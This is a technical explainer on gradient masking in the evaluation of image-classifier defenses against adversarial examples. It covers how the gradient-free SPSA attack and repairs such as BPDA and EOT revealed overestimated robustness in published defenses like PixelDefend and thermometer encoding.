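# Gradient-free attacks as a test for gradient masking: SPSA and the guidelines for evaluating adversarial robustness

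## What gradient masking is and why a failed attack proves little

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the standard example, in which adding a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. According to Goodfellow (2018), Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in a late 2013 paper, and Battista Biggio's group had published similar work earlier that year.

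Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which they test by attacking them. The strongest attacks usually follow the model's gradient, the derivative that relates its output to each pixel of the input. Some defenses only make that gradient useless, so the attack fails and the model looks robust even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. An attack that needs only the model's outputs can expose it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used one such attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), against published defenses in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes gradient-free attacks in its checklist for evaluating defenses.

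### Budgets, access and the standard attack

With no limit on the change, an attacker could defeat any classifier, for example by replacing a photo of a panda with one of a gibbon. An evaluation therefore sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual measure for images, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. A typical budget for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, is 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not respect such limits, but a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

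Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Evaluations of defenses normally grant white-box access, because a defense should not rely on its workings staying secret. An attack designed with full knowledge of a particular defense is called an adaptive attack.

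A gradient-based attack uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. Score-based attacks use the score for every class, while decision-based (or hard-label) attacks use only the predicted label. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target.

Whatever the route, the attacker needs a number to push down. Uesato and colleagues use the margin loss, the score of the true class y minus the highest other score:

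J(x) = s(x, y) − max over j ≠ y of s(x, j)

Suppose the model's logits, the raw numbers it computes before turning them into probabilities, are 5.0 for "panda" and 3.2 for "gibbon", the closest rival, on this photograph. The loss is the difference between them, 1.8. If the loss is below zero, the model has misclassified the image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient-based attack, usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

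x ← Π[x − α∇J(x)]

Here ∇J(x) is the gradient at the current image, α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest image within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Π clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε. Single-step attacks need less computation. The best known is the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss.

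### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Ordinary accuracy on a random sample of test images is an unbiased estimate of the model's average performance. A robustness test, however, is meant to measure accuracy against the best possible attack, which usually can't be computed for a network of realistic size. An attack searches a space with thousands of dimensions (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image) and can miss adversarial examples. Every one it finds is real, so the true accuracy can be no higher than the measured figure and may be much lower.

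One working attack is enough to break a defense, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because someone applied them with a correctable error. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists errors that can be quite mundane, such as too few iterations, a bad step size and the wrong loss function. Running many undirected trials doesn't make up for the lack of a good search. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it.

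Uesato and colleagues put the problem formally. The adversarial risk L is the expected worst loss within the budget:

L = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

where m is the model, ℓ the loss, and the expectation runs over inputs x with their true labels y. Since nobody can compute the maximum, a real evaluation substitutes whatever one particular attack f comes up with, and this gives the surrogate risk:

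L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ]

No attack can do better than the maximum, so L̂(f) never exceeds L. The gap between them is the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0, risk is one minus accuracy. Suppose that attack f leaves a model with 75% accuracy and a stronger attack g leaves it with 10%, which are close to the figures that Uesato and colleagues report for the PixelDefend defense. Then L̂(f) is 0.25 and L̂(g) is 0.90. The true risk is at least 0.90, and higher if g also missed some adversarial examples, so the obscurity to f is at least 0.65, or 65 percentage points. Attack f alone established little about the obscurity, because a measured accuracy of 75% is consistent with any value from 0 to 75 points.

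High obscurity can have a trivial cause. If PGD stops after two steps, it will miss adversarial examples even on a model with good gradients, and running it for longer fixes the problem. Under gradient masking, running it for longer does not help, because following the gradient does not lead to adversarial examples.

### Hiding the gradient

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that construct "a model that does not have useful gradients". Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example and so has no gradient for an attack to follow. Later usage covers any model that has adversarial examples but whose gradients are no use for finding them. The adversarial examples must exist, because a model without any would be robust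 even if its gradients were useless.

Goodfellow and Papernot explain the flaw in such defenses with a thought experiment. An image classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. Changing a pixel slightly shifts these probabilities, and an attacker can use the gradient to work out which changes favour "cat". Suppose the softmax is replaced by a hard maximum, which outputs 1 for the top class and 0 for all the others. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD run on that output never leaves its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy stays close to the accuracy on clean images. But the top class for every image is the same as before, so the new model misclassifies every image that the old one did. An attacker with white-box access could put the softmax back, and one without it could train a smooth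 substitute model and use adversarial examples made on the substitute to attack the original.

A subtler version keeps the softmax but sharpens it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises the panda's margin from 1.8 to 180, again without changing any decision. The probability of "panda" is then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has a gradient proportional to one minus that probability, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. The margin loss uses the scores themselves, so its gradient stays nonzero.

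Gradients can become useless to an attacker by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to tell blank from filled bubbles on ballot papers. PGD and two related attacks failed against three convolutional networks, which kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. This cannot be genuine robustness. Numerical instability had caused backpropagation to return gradients of zero, and the attacks worked once the researchers switched to a loss based on differences between logits.

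One can also test directly whether a gradient carries any information by replacing it with noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers defenses that compress an image before classifying it. Only one of them withstood 400 steps of PGD at a large budget. The attack on that defense did about as well when random noise replaced the gradient, so the original gradient had contributed almost nothing.

### Masking that a model learns

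Training can produce masking unintentionally. In adversarial training, a widely used defense, the model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. Multi-step attacks such as PGD require a lot of computation, so early work on large datasets used a single-step attack instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a model trained this way can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can develop sharp bends close to each image, which make the gradient misleading, so that a single step along it produces examples that are easy to classify.

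Their main evidence comes from an Inception v3 network that had gone through single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 16/256. The single-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, not far above the 22.0% on clean images, whereas it gave 69.6% on an undefended network of the same design. They then modified the attack to move the image by a random step of half the budget, compute the gradient at the new point, and use the other half to follow it. The error rate rose to 64.8%. Two successive gradient steps gave only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better on this network than a step along the gradient. The gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, but it was not unusually small. Its average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the undefended network.

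Papernot and colleagues had found a similar pattern with transfer attacks. When they trained a network on single-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.15, single-step attacks at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time when computed directly on the network and 39% of the time when transferred from a substitute model. When they trained it at ε = 0.3, both rates fell to about 1%, which they took as a sign that training on larger perturbations works. That conclusion now seems too optimistic, because both attacks were single-step, and Goodfellow and Papernot report that iterative attacks usually fool models trained this way.

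Training that uses more compute may not prevent gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, reports Li and colleagues' finding that TRADES, a multi-step method, can also produce masking under some hyperparameter settings and so lead to overestimates of robustness.

### Masking that a designer builds in

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defense's design. They introduced the term in a survey of defenses from one 2018 conference and found that most of them relied on the effect. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

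- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, typically because the defense includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value by a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and small changes to the pixel mostly leave the row as it was.
- Stochastic gradients depend on chance. One defense resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next.
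- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts an image with a generative model before the classifier sees it, and backpropagation has to multiply together a derivative for every stage. A hundred factors of 0.5 come to about 10⁻³⁰.

Simple rounding can shatter gradients. *MoCo-EA* (2026) describes an experiment that rounds every pixel to the nearest fifth, which makes the gradient vanish in most regions and is enough to break conventional gradient-based attacks. Engineers can also cause shattering when they aren't thinking about security. Quantization, which stores a network's numbers at low precision to save memory and power, relies on rounding, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the resulting masking can make a compressed model look safer than it is. The ballot networks show that learned and built-in masking can't always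 be clearly separated. Their masking came from numerical instability, which Athalye and colleagues count as a form of shattering, but nobody had designed a defense for them.

In all these cases the attacker can still run the model forward and read its scores, though a randomized defense makes the scores noisy. SPSA estimates a gradient from those scores alone.

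## How the SPSA attack works and what it found

James Spall developed SPSA for problems where one can measure a system's performance but has no formula to differentiate. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) gives the example of timing a city's traffic lights. Adjusting one light at a time and measuring the traffic after each change would take years. SPSA instead changes all the settings at once, at random, then makes the opposite change and compares the two results. Uesato and colleagues turned this into an attack by treating the pixel values as the settings and the margin loss J as the measurement.

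### One step of the attack

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Let x_t be the image at iteration t, with D pixel values. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Draw n random vectors v, each with D entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each vector, evaluate the loss at x_t + δv and at x_t − δv. The number δ sets how far from the image the attack probes, and is separate from the budget ε.
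3. Subtract the second loss from the first and divide by 2δ. This gives the slope of the loss in the direction v.
4. Multiply the slope by v⁻¹, the vector with entries 1/v_j, to get one estimate of the gradient.
5. Average the n estimates, move the image against the average, and project the result back into the budget.

In symbols, the estimate from the i-th vector is

ĝ_i = [J(x_t + δv_i) − J(x_t − δv_i)] / (2δ) · v_i⁻¹

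Uesato and colleagues' printed algorithm omits the subscript t in the second term. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, give the formula with x_t in both terms. This must be the intended formula, since the two probes have to lie on opposite sides of the same image.

An example with two pixel values shows why this works. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1) and the loss is linear near the image. The draw (1, 1) gives a slope of 4, so the estimate is (4, 4). The draw (1, −1) gives a slope of 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). The other two draws are the negatives of these and give the same estimates. Neither estimate is accurate alone, but their average is (3, 1), the exact gradient.

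Step 4 divides by the random entries, which restricts how one can draw them. Spall requires entries that are independent and symmetric about zero, with a finite average value of 1/|v_j|. Draws of ±1 satisfy the last condition because 1/|v_j| is always 1. Gaussian draws fall close to zero too often to satisfy it. Among 3,072 Gaussian draws, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, two or three will typically be smaller than 0.001 in size, and dividing by them inflates the estimates for those pixels more than a thousandfold. Sadegh and Spall's *Optimal Random Perturbations for Stochastic Approximation using a Simultaneous Perturbation Gradient Approximation* shows that a two-valued ± distribution gives the smallest mean squared error in the long run.

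### NES and ZOO

The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) also compares losses at nearby points, but it draws Gaussian vectors. Spall's condition does not rule this out, because NES multiplies the difference in loss by the random vector instead of dividing by it, so an entry near zero does no harm. *Theoretical Study and Comparison of SPSA and RDSA Algorithms with Different Perturbations* (Chen, 2021) makes the same distinction between SPSA and another method that multiplies. Multiplying and dividing give the same result when the entries are ±1, since 1/v_j then equals v_j.

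NES estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over Gaussian noise around the image. Ilyas and colleagues then take a PGD step using only the sign of each entry in this estimate. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, their attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries.

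*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced zeroth order optimization (ZOO), an attack that changes one pixel value at a time to estimate the gradient. Each pixel value takes two evaluations, and a 299×299 colour image has 268,203 pixel values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 evaluations. ZOO therefore estimates the slope for a small batch of pixel values, updates those, and moves on to another batch.

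### How accurate the estimate is

Uesato and colleagues do not work out how close SPSA's averaged estimate comes to the true gradient, but the arithmetic is short if the loss is linear near the image. Write g for the true gradient. The difference between the two probes is then exactly 2δ(g·v), so with ±1 draws each estimate equals (g·v)v. Its entry for pixel value j is

g_j + Σ over k ≠ j of g_k v_k v_j

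The products v_k v_j are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is unbiased. The sum is also the error, and it can be large, because every other pixel contributes to it. The squared length of (g·v)v is D(g·v)², and the average of (g·v)² is |g|². The expected squared error of one estimate is therefore

D|g|² − 2|g|² + |g|² = (D − 1)|g|²

Averaging n independent estimates divides this by n. What matters most to an attacker is the direction of the estimate, which one can measure by its cosine with the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle):

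cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (D − 1)/n)

With n = 8,192, the batch size in the main experiments, the cosine is about 0.85 for CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) and about 0.23 for a 224×224 colour image (D = 150,528). These values are calculated for an idealized loss, and a real network will deviate from them.

The low cosine of 0.23 matters less over a whole attack, which takes many steps and draws new vectors for each. Spall points out that the errors tend to cancel over a long run. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the steps together would average 819,200 draws, giving a cosine of about 0.92. In practice the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so the gain is smaller.

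The formula also shows that SPSA does not always need the fewest evaluations to estimate a single gradient. On CIFAR-10, changing the pixel values one at a time takes 6,144 evaluations and would give the exact gradient of a linear loss, while SPSA uses 16,384 evaluations for an approximate one. But SPSA can update the whole image after far fewer evaluations than there are pixel values, which matters more for large images. Changing all the pixel values together also typically changes the loss by about √D times as much as changing one, or 55 times for CIFAR-10, and a larger change is less likely to be lost to rounding.

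### Why the probe distance matters

Suppose a single number x measures the change to an image, and the margin is 1 − 10x before a defense rounds it down to the nearest multiple of 0.05. When the attack is at x = 0.002, the defense rounds the margin from 0.98 to 0.95. Backpropagation through the rounded function returns a gradient of 0, because its graph is a staircase that is flat at that point.

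With δ = 0.001, the probes are at 0.003 and 0.001. Both margins round down to 0.95, so SPSA also returns 0. With δ = 0.01, the probes are at 0.012 and −0.008, where the rounded margins are 0.85 and 1.05. The estimate is (0.85 − 1.05)/0.02 = −10, which is the slope of the unrounded margin.

So to get around masking, a gradient-free attack has to probe far enough to cross the steps, preferably several of them. In this example, δ = 0.004 crosses only two and gives −12.5. If δ is too small, the attack avoids backpropagation but still reproduces the useless gradient, and it uses much more computation to do so.

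Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, had this problem when they estimated gradients one pixel at a time. A distance of 0.01 worked for a loss based on logits. For cross-entropy they needed 1.0, the entire range of a pixel in their images of handwritten digits, because smaller changes did not move the probabilities. They also attacked a digit classifier that had gone through single-step adversarial training. Their single-step attack with estimated gradients succeeded on only 2.8% of images, about the same as the version with true gradients. Adding a random move before estimating the gradient raised this to 32.2%. The original estimates had accurately reflected a misleading gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fix for gradient-based attacks.

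A large δ can also make the estimate inaccurate. On a curved loss, widely spaced probes measure the average slope over a region, which may differ from the slope at the image. Spall gives the resulting bias as proportional to δ². On a problem with ten variables, Sadegh and Spall found that the mean squared error was 0.0052 at the best perturbation size they tried, 0.25, and 0.1061 at size 1. No single δ works best for every problem, so an evaluator should try several, especially on an unfamiliar defense, where nobody knows the width of the steps in advance.

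### Settings and cost

Uesato and colleagues used δ = 0.01, a batch size of 8,192 and at most 100 iterations. They replaced the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimizer that smooths the gradient over successive iterations, and set its learning rate to 0.01. The values of δ and the learning rate presumably refer to pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If they referred to the 0–255 scale, 100 iterations of Adam could change a pixel by only about 1, far short of the CIFAR-10 budget of 8. On the 0–1 scale, a δ of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.5 out of 255. This is slightly more than the ImageNet budget of 2, which is allowed because only the final image has to stay within the budget.

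Each iteration needs two evaluations per vector, 16,384 in all, so a full run takes about 1.6 million evaluations per image. Many runs finished in fewer than ten iterations because the attack stopped once the margin fell below −5. The researchers tested 1,000 images per defense, except for PixelDefend, which runs its own optimization every time it classifies an image and so limited them to 100.

They chose the large batch for reliability after comparing SPSA, NES and ZOO on an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy on clean images. The comparison used 100 images, a budget of 2 and up to 300 iterations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after each attack (the original caption begins "Attack success rate", but the figures are accuracies). The last column gives the result of the cosine formula for one SPSA step on a 224×224 image.

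| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO | Calculated cosine for SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% | 0.04 |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% | 0.06 |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.23 |

An evaluator who stopped at a batch size of 256 would have measured 29% robust accuracy for an undefended network. SPSA and NES gave nearly identical results throughout, as expected, because for a linear loss, NES's Gaussian draws raise the expected squared error only from (D − 1)/n to (D + 1)/n times |g|². ZOO did much worse. At the smallest batch size, its 300 iterations produce 76,800 single-pixel estimates, enough to cover about half of the image's pixel values once. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO because it left out techniques that ZOO's designers use on large images, such as concentrating on the most important pixels.

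Smaller images are much easier to attack. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SPSA cut accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 evaluations per image, and SPSA, NES and ZOO all reduced it to 0% within 32,768. Uesato and colleagues concluded that the choice of gradient-free optimizer is relatively unimportant. That seems right for SPSA and NES, but for ZOO on ImageNet it holds only with a very large amount of computation.

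Bhagoji and colleagues reported less favorable results for SPSA. On handwritten digits, it succeeded on 96.7% of images with 8,000 queries, compared with 98.4% for a method that estimates slopes for random groups of pixels. SPSA was also more sensitive to δ and the step size. But they used a single random direction per step, so their version lacked the averaging that Uesato and colleagues relied on.

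### Which attack broke which defense

SPSA is the best-known part of the 2018 paper, but it was responsible for only some of the broken defenses. For the first attack in the next table, Uesato and colleagues repeated the kind of test that the defense's designers had used, under standardized conditions. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | First attack | Accuracy | Second attack | Accuracy |
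|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | Transfer from the undefended model | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | Transfer from the undefended model | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| Denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | Transfer from the undefended model | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | Transfer from 21 fixed versions of the model | 36% | Gradient descent on the average margin | about 1% |
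| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

JPEG compression resembles the staircase example because the encoder rounds values, which leaves the complete system without a useful derivative. The original test avoided this problem by attacking the classifier without the compression. SPSA could attack both together. The defense was already weak, since only 15% of images survived even the weaker attack.

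PixelDefend, the defense with vanishing gradients, is a more striking case because it had looked much stronger. However, Uesato and colleagues attacked their own faster implementation, which searches for a more likely image by gradient descent instead of pixel by pixel. The 10% figure also comes from 100 images, so it could easily be off by several points. They suspected that an attack using more computation would find further adversarial examples, in which case PixelDefend's slowness was obscuring some of its weakness.

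The denoiser, a neural network that cleans up the image before classification, had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. Its designers had described their own test as white-box, but they had computed the adversarial examples on the classifier alone, and such examples often fail once the denoiser has altered them. The denoiser is differentiable and its gradients were usable, so Uesato and colleagues did not need a gradient-free attack. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and broke the defense with ordinary PGD.

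Random resizing had come second in the same competition. The researchers attacked it by drawing a new resizing and padding at every step and following the gradient for that draw. Over many steps, this lowers the average margin. They also defeated a detector that flags images with low probability under a generative model. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples, but none after they added the image's improbability to the loss that PGD minimizes. In all three cases, the researchers succeeded by giving a gradient-based attack the right objective, which takes far less computation than estimating gradients from scores.

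### The network that SPSA did not break

The last defense in the table is a network adversarially trained with PGD. Uesato and colleagues had no particular reason to think its gradients were misleading, since it contains no rounding, randomness or long optimization. But single-step adversarial training was known to cause masking, and a subtler form of masking might have survived training against a stronger attack. If the loss surface had many small bumps, probes at a finite distance could reveal an overall slope that the exact gradient misses.

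SPSA left the network with 51% accuracy, four points more than PGD did, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The two attacks also reached similar final margins on almost every image, so SPSA had not found much better directions and just fallen short of changing the label.

This negative result is somewhat informative because SPSA had a fair chance of succeeding. It had broken PixelDefend with the same settings, dataset and budget. Its gradient estimates on CIFAR-10 images should also be fairly accurate, with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of about 0.85 if the loss is close to linear. If PGD had been failing because of small bumps in the loss surface, SPSA would probably have beaten it on more than two images. The result also fitted earlier evidence that PGD reaches similar losses from different random starts and comes close to the true optimum on networks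 small enough to calculate it exactly.

Uesato and colleagues nevertheless called their evidence "far from conclusive", and the results support their caution. PGD broke about 4% of the images that SPSA did not, so SPSA missed adversarial examples that existed. Both attacks also minimize the same margin loss by moving downhill from a random start, so they could get stuck in the same places. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowers the network's accuracy to about 46.8%, which is still an upper bound.

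## What follows when a gradient-free attack wins

SPSA did worse than PGD on the adversarially trained network, as one would expect of an attack that has to estimate what PGD can compute. Suppose it had done better. The usual conclusion would be that the network masks its gradients. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
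2. If a model's gradients are useful, a well-run gradient-based attack comes close to the best white-box attack.
3. The gradient-free attack broke inputs that the gradient-based attack failed to break, under the same budget.

If all three premises hold, either the model masks its gradients or someone ran the gradient-based attack badly. In both cases the original robust accuracy was too high, because every new adversarial example is real. This second conclusion doesn't depend on the first two premises, which only help to explain why the gradient-based attack failed.

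### Testing the premises

The premise about access is true by definition, since an attacker who has the model's weights can always ignore them and send queries. But gradient-based attacks are not always stronger than gradient-free ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows that rounding an undefended network's logits very finely creates the staircase problem again, so PGD fails while an attack that estimates slopes from outputs still works. A white-box attacker could delete the rounding, so greater access still helps, but PGD does not make use of it automatically. The same researchers found this flaw in a published defense. It applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which equals y mathematically but made the computed gradients unstable, and removing the step broke the defense.

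The premise that gradient-based attacks are close to the best possible attack rests on experience rather than proof. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, names gradient descent as the main thing that a 2017 paper on attacks got right. SPSA also found almost nothing that PGD had missed on the adversarially trained network, which fits the premise.

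A handful of new adversarial examples from a gradient-free attack is weak evidence of masking. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran two automated variants of PGD with no limit on the perturbation, where adversarial examples certainly exist. The attacks still failed on two to five of ten images for five published defenses, and on all ten for a sixth. Either these models mask their gradients to some extent, or a good gradient-based attack can fail on a model that doesn't. The samples are tiny, though, and an attack that fails without a limit may still do well within the perturbation budget.

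For a fair comparison, both attacks should also be run against the complete defense on the same images. On JPEG compression and PixelDefend, SPSA beat transfer attacks, which had never used the complete system's gradients. Those results showed that the defenses were weak, but attributing their apparent strength to masking required knowing how the defenses work.

An attack on a randomized model can also succeed by luck. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense that draws random numbers every time it classifies an image. PGD did poorly, but a few thousand random perturbations per image cut accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. However, the model misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attack that gets 100 tries has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one error, whether or not it has found a harmful perturbation. To guard against this, Athalye and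 colleagues also applied a stricter test to two randomized defenses, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

### Faults in the attack

Pintor and colleagues list six ways a gradient-based attack can fail. Two involve missing or noisy gradients, which amount to masking. The other four are returning the wrong point, stopping before the search converges, attacking a poor stand-in for the real defense, and getting stuck in a region with no adversarial examples. Any of these four can let a gradient-free attack win on a model with usable gradients.

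Returning the wrong point is a common programming error. The PGD code in four popular libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search, even if that point did not fool the model and an earlier one had. When the researchers repeated the original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defense, PGD found an adversarial example but discarded it on 23% of images. SPSA, as Uesato and colleagues ran it, stops once the margin is well below zero, so it is unlikely to lose an example this way. SPSA could therefore beat PGD partly because of a bug in the PGD code. The fix is to keep the best point found so far.

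Stopping too early can matter even more. A defense built from several diverse networks kept 48% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD but 0% against 100, so its gradients had been usable. The original evaluation of a detector used a version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. The gradients were so small that the attack made little progress, and the defense appeared to have 77% robust accuracy. The normal version with twice as many steps reduced this to 1%.

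*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many robustness tests still rely on unverified implementations, mismatched models and uneven computational budgets. An uneven budget could favour either PGD or SPSA when the two are compared.

Pintor and colleagues argue that evaluators can find such faults by inspecting the path that the gradient-based attack took, without running a gradient-free attack. This seems a sensible first step, because it takes much less computation and identifies the fault, whereas a gradient-free attack only shows that one exists. However, they acknowledge that their checks cover only known faults, and a gradient-free attack can expose one that nobody has catalogued.

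### Five signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues give five signs that a defense is obfuscating its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points within the budget, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not.
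- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

A gradient-free attack that beats PGD is an example of the black-box sign of masking. The researchers caution that their list of signs may not cover every case of masking. The list also doesn't distinguish masking from a badly run attack. For example, ten-step PGD on the ensemble of diverse networks failed on three images out of ten, even with no limit on perturbation size, because it used too few steps.

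Athalye and colleagues surveyed nine defenses, accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not intended as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, each within the limits its designers had set. They could not reduce the accuracy of the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below what the designers had claimed.

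A defense's own evaluation can contain a warning sign that goes unnoticed, as happened with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of binary digits. The designers could not run ordinary PGD on binary digits, so they devised an iterative attack that works on the encoded image and trained a network against it. The network kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They also tried a transfer attack, using adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network. This attack had no access to the defended network, yet it lowered accuracy to 67%, 13 points below the white-box result.

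### Repairing the gradient

The 67% was still far too high. Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient, attacked the network again and measured 30% accuracy. The original accuracy had been overestimated by at least 50 points, and the transfer attack had revealed only 13 of them. This is the main reason a win for a gradient-free or transfer attack should lead to a better gradient-based attack, not just a new figure in the results table.

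The repair they used is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, so the outputs are exact. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the component that lacks a usable derivative with a similar function that has one. In the earlier staircase example, BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass and differentiates the unrounded margin, 1 − 10x, in the backward pass. This gives the slope of −10 without any probes.

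For thermometer encoding with ten levels, digit k is 1 if the pixel value x is greater than k/10. The replacement is

g(x)_k = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

The replacement must be rounded up to give the digit, although Athalye and colleagues write that it is rounded down. If x = 0.66, the replacements for the first six digits run from 0.56 to 0.06 and have a slope of 1. The last four are 0 and have a slope of 0. The attacker therefore adds up the loss gradients for the first six digits. This sum only roughly predicts how the loss changes with the pixel, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

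Many defenses process the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and the processed image looks much like the original. Against these defenses, the attacker can treat the processing as if it changed nothing in the backward pass, but must still apply it in the forward pass. An attack that skipped it in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

Randomized defenses need a different repair, expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation and f the classifier, then

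∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the attacker can draw several transformations at each step and average the gradients. Ten draws per step were enough against a defense that randomly switches off neurons, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The attackers also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero, which had made the gradients explode. Averaging does not help if the attack has the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues describe a detector that survived PGD with EOT because PGD made the classifier suspiciously confident. They instead matched the logits of an ordinary image from another class, and once they combined this with EOT the detector caught nothing.

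Attackers use reparameterization against defenses that run a long optimization on the image. They write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defense leaves every image h(z) unchanged. They then search over z, and backpropagation can skip the optimization. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, so the attacker looks for adversarial examples among the images the model can produce. Such examples exist and would defeat a defense that always found the closest image. Defense-GAN finds it only approximately, which disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, which makes Defense-GAN the partial break in the survey.

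For four defenses, the table compares the accuracy their designers reported with the accuracy after a repaired attack. The budget is 0.031 under the ℓ∞ norm, except for the input transformations, whose designers used a different measure of distance.

| Defense | Dataset | Repair | Reported accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
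| Input transformations (JPEG compression and others) | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

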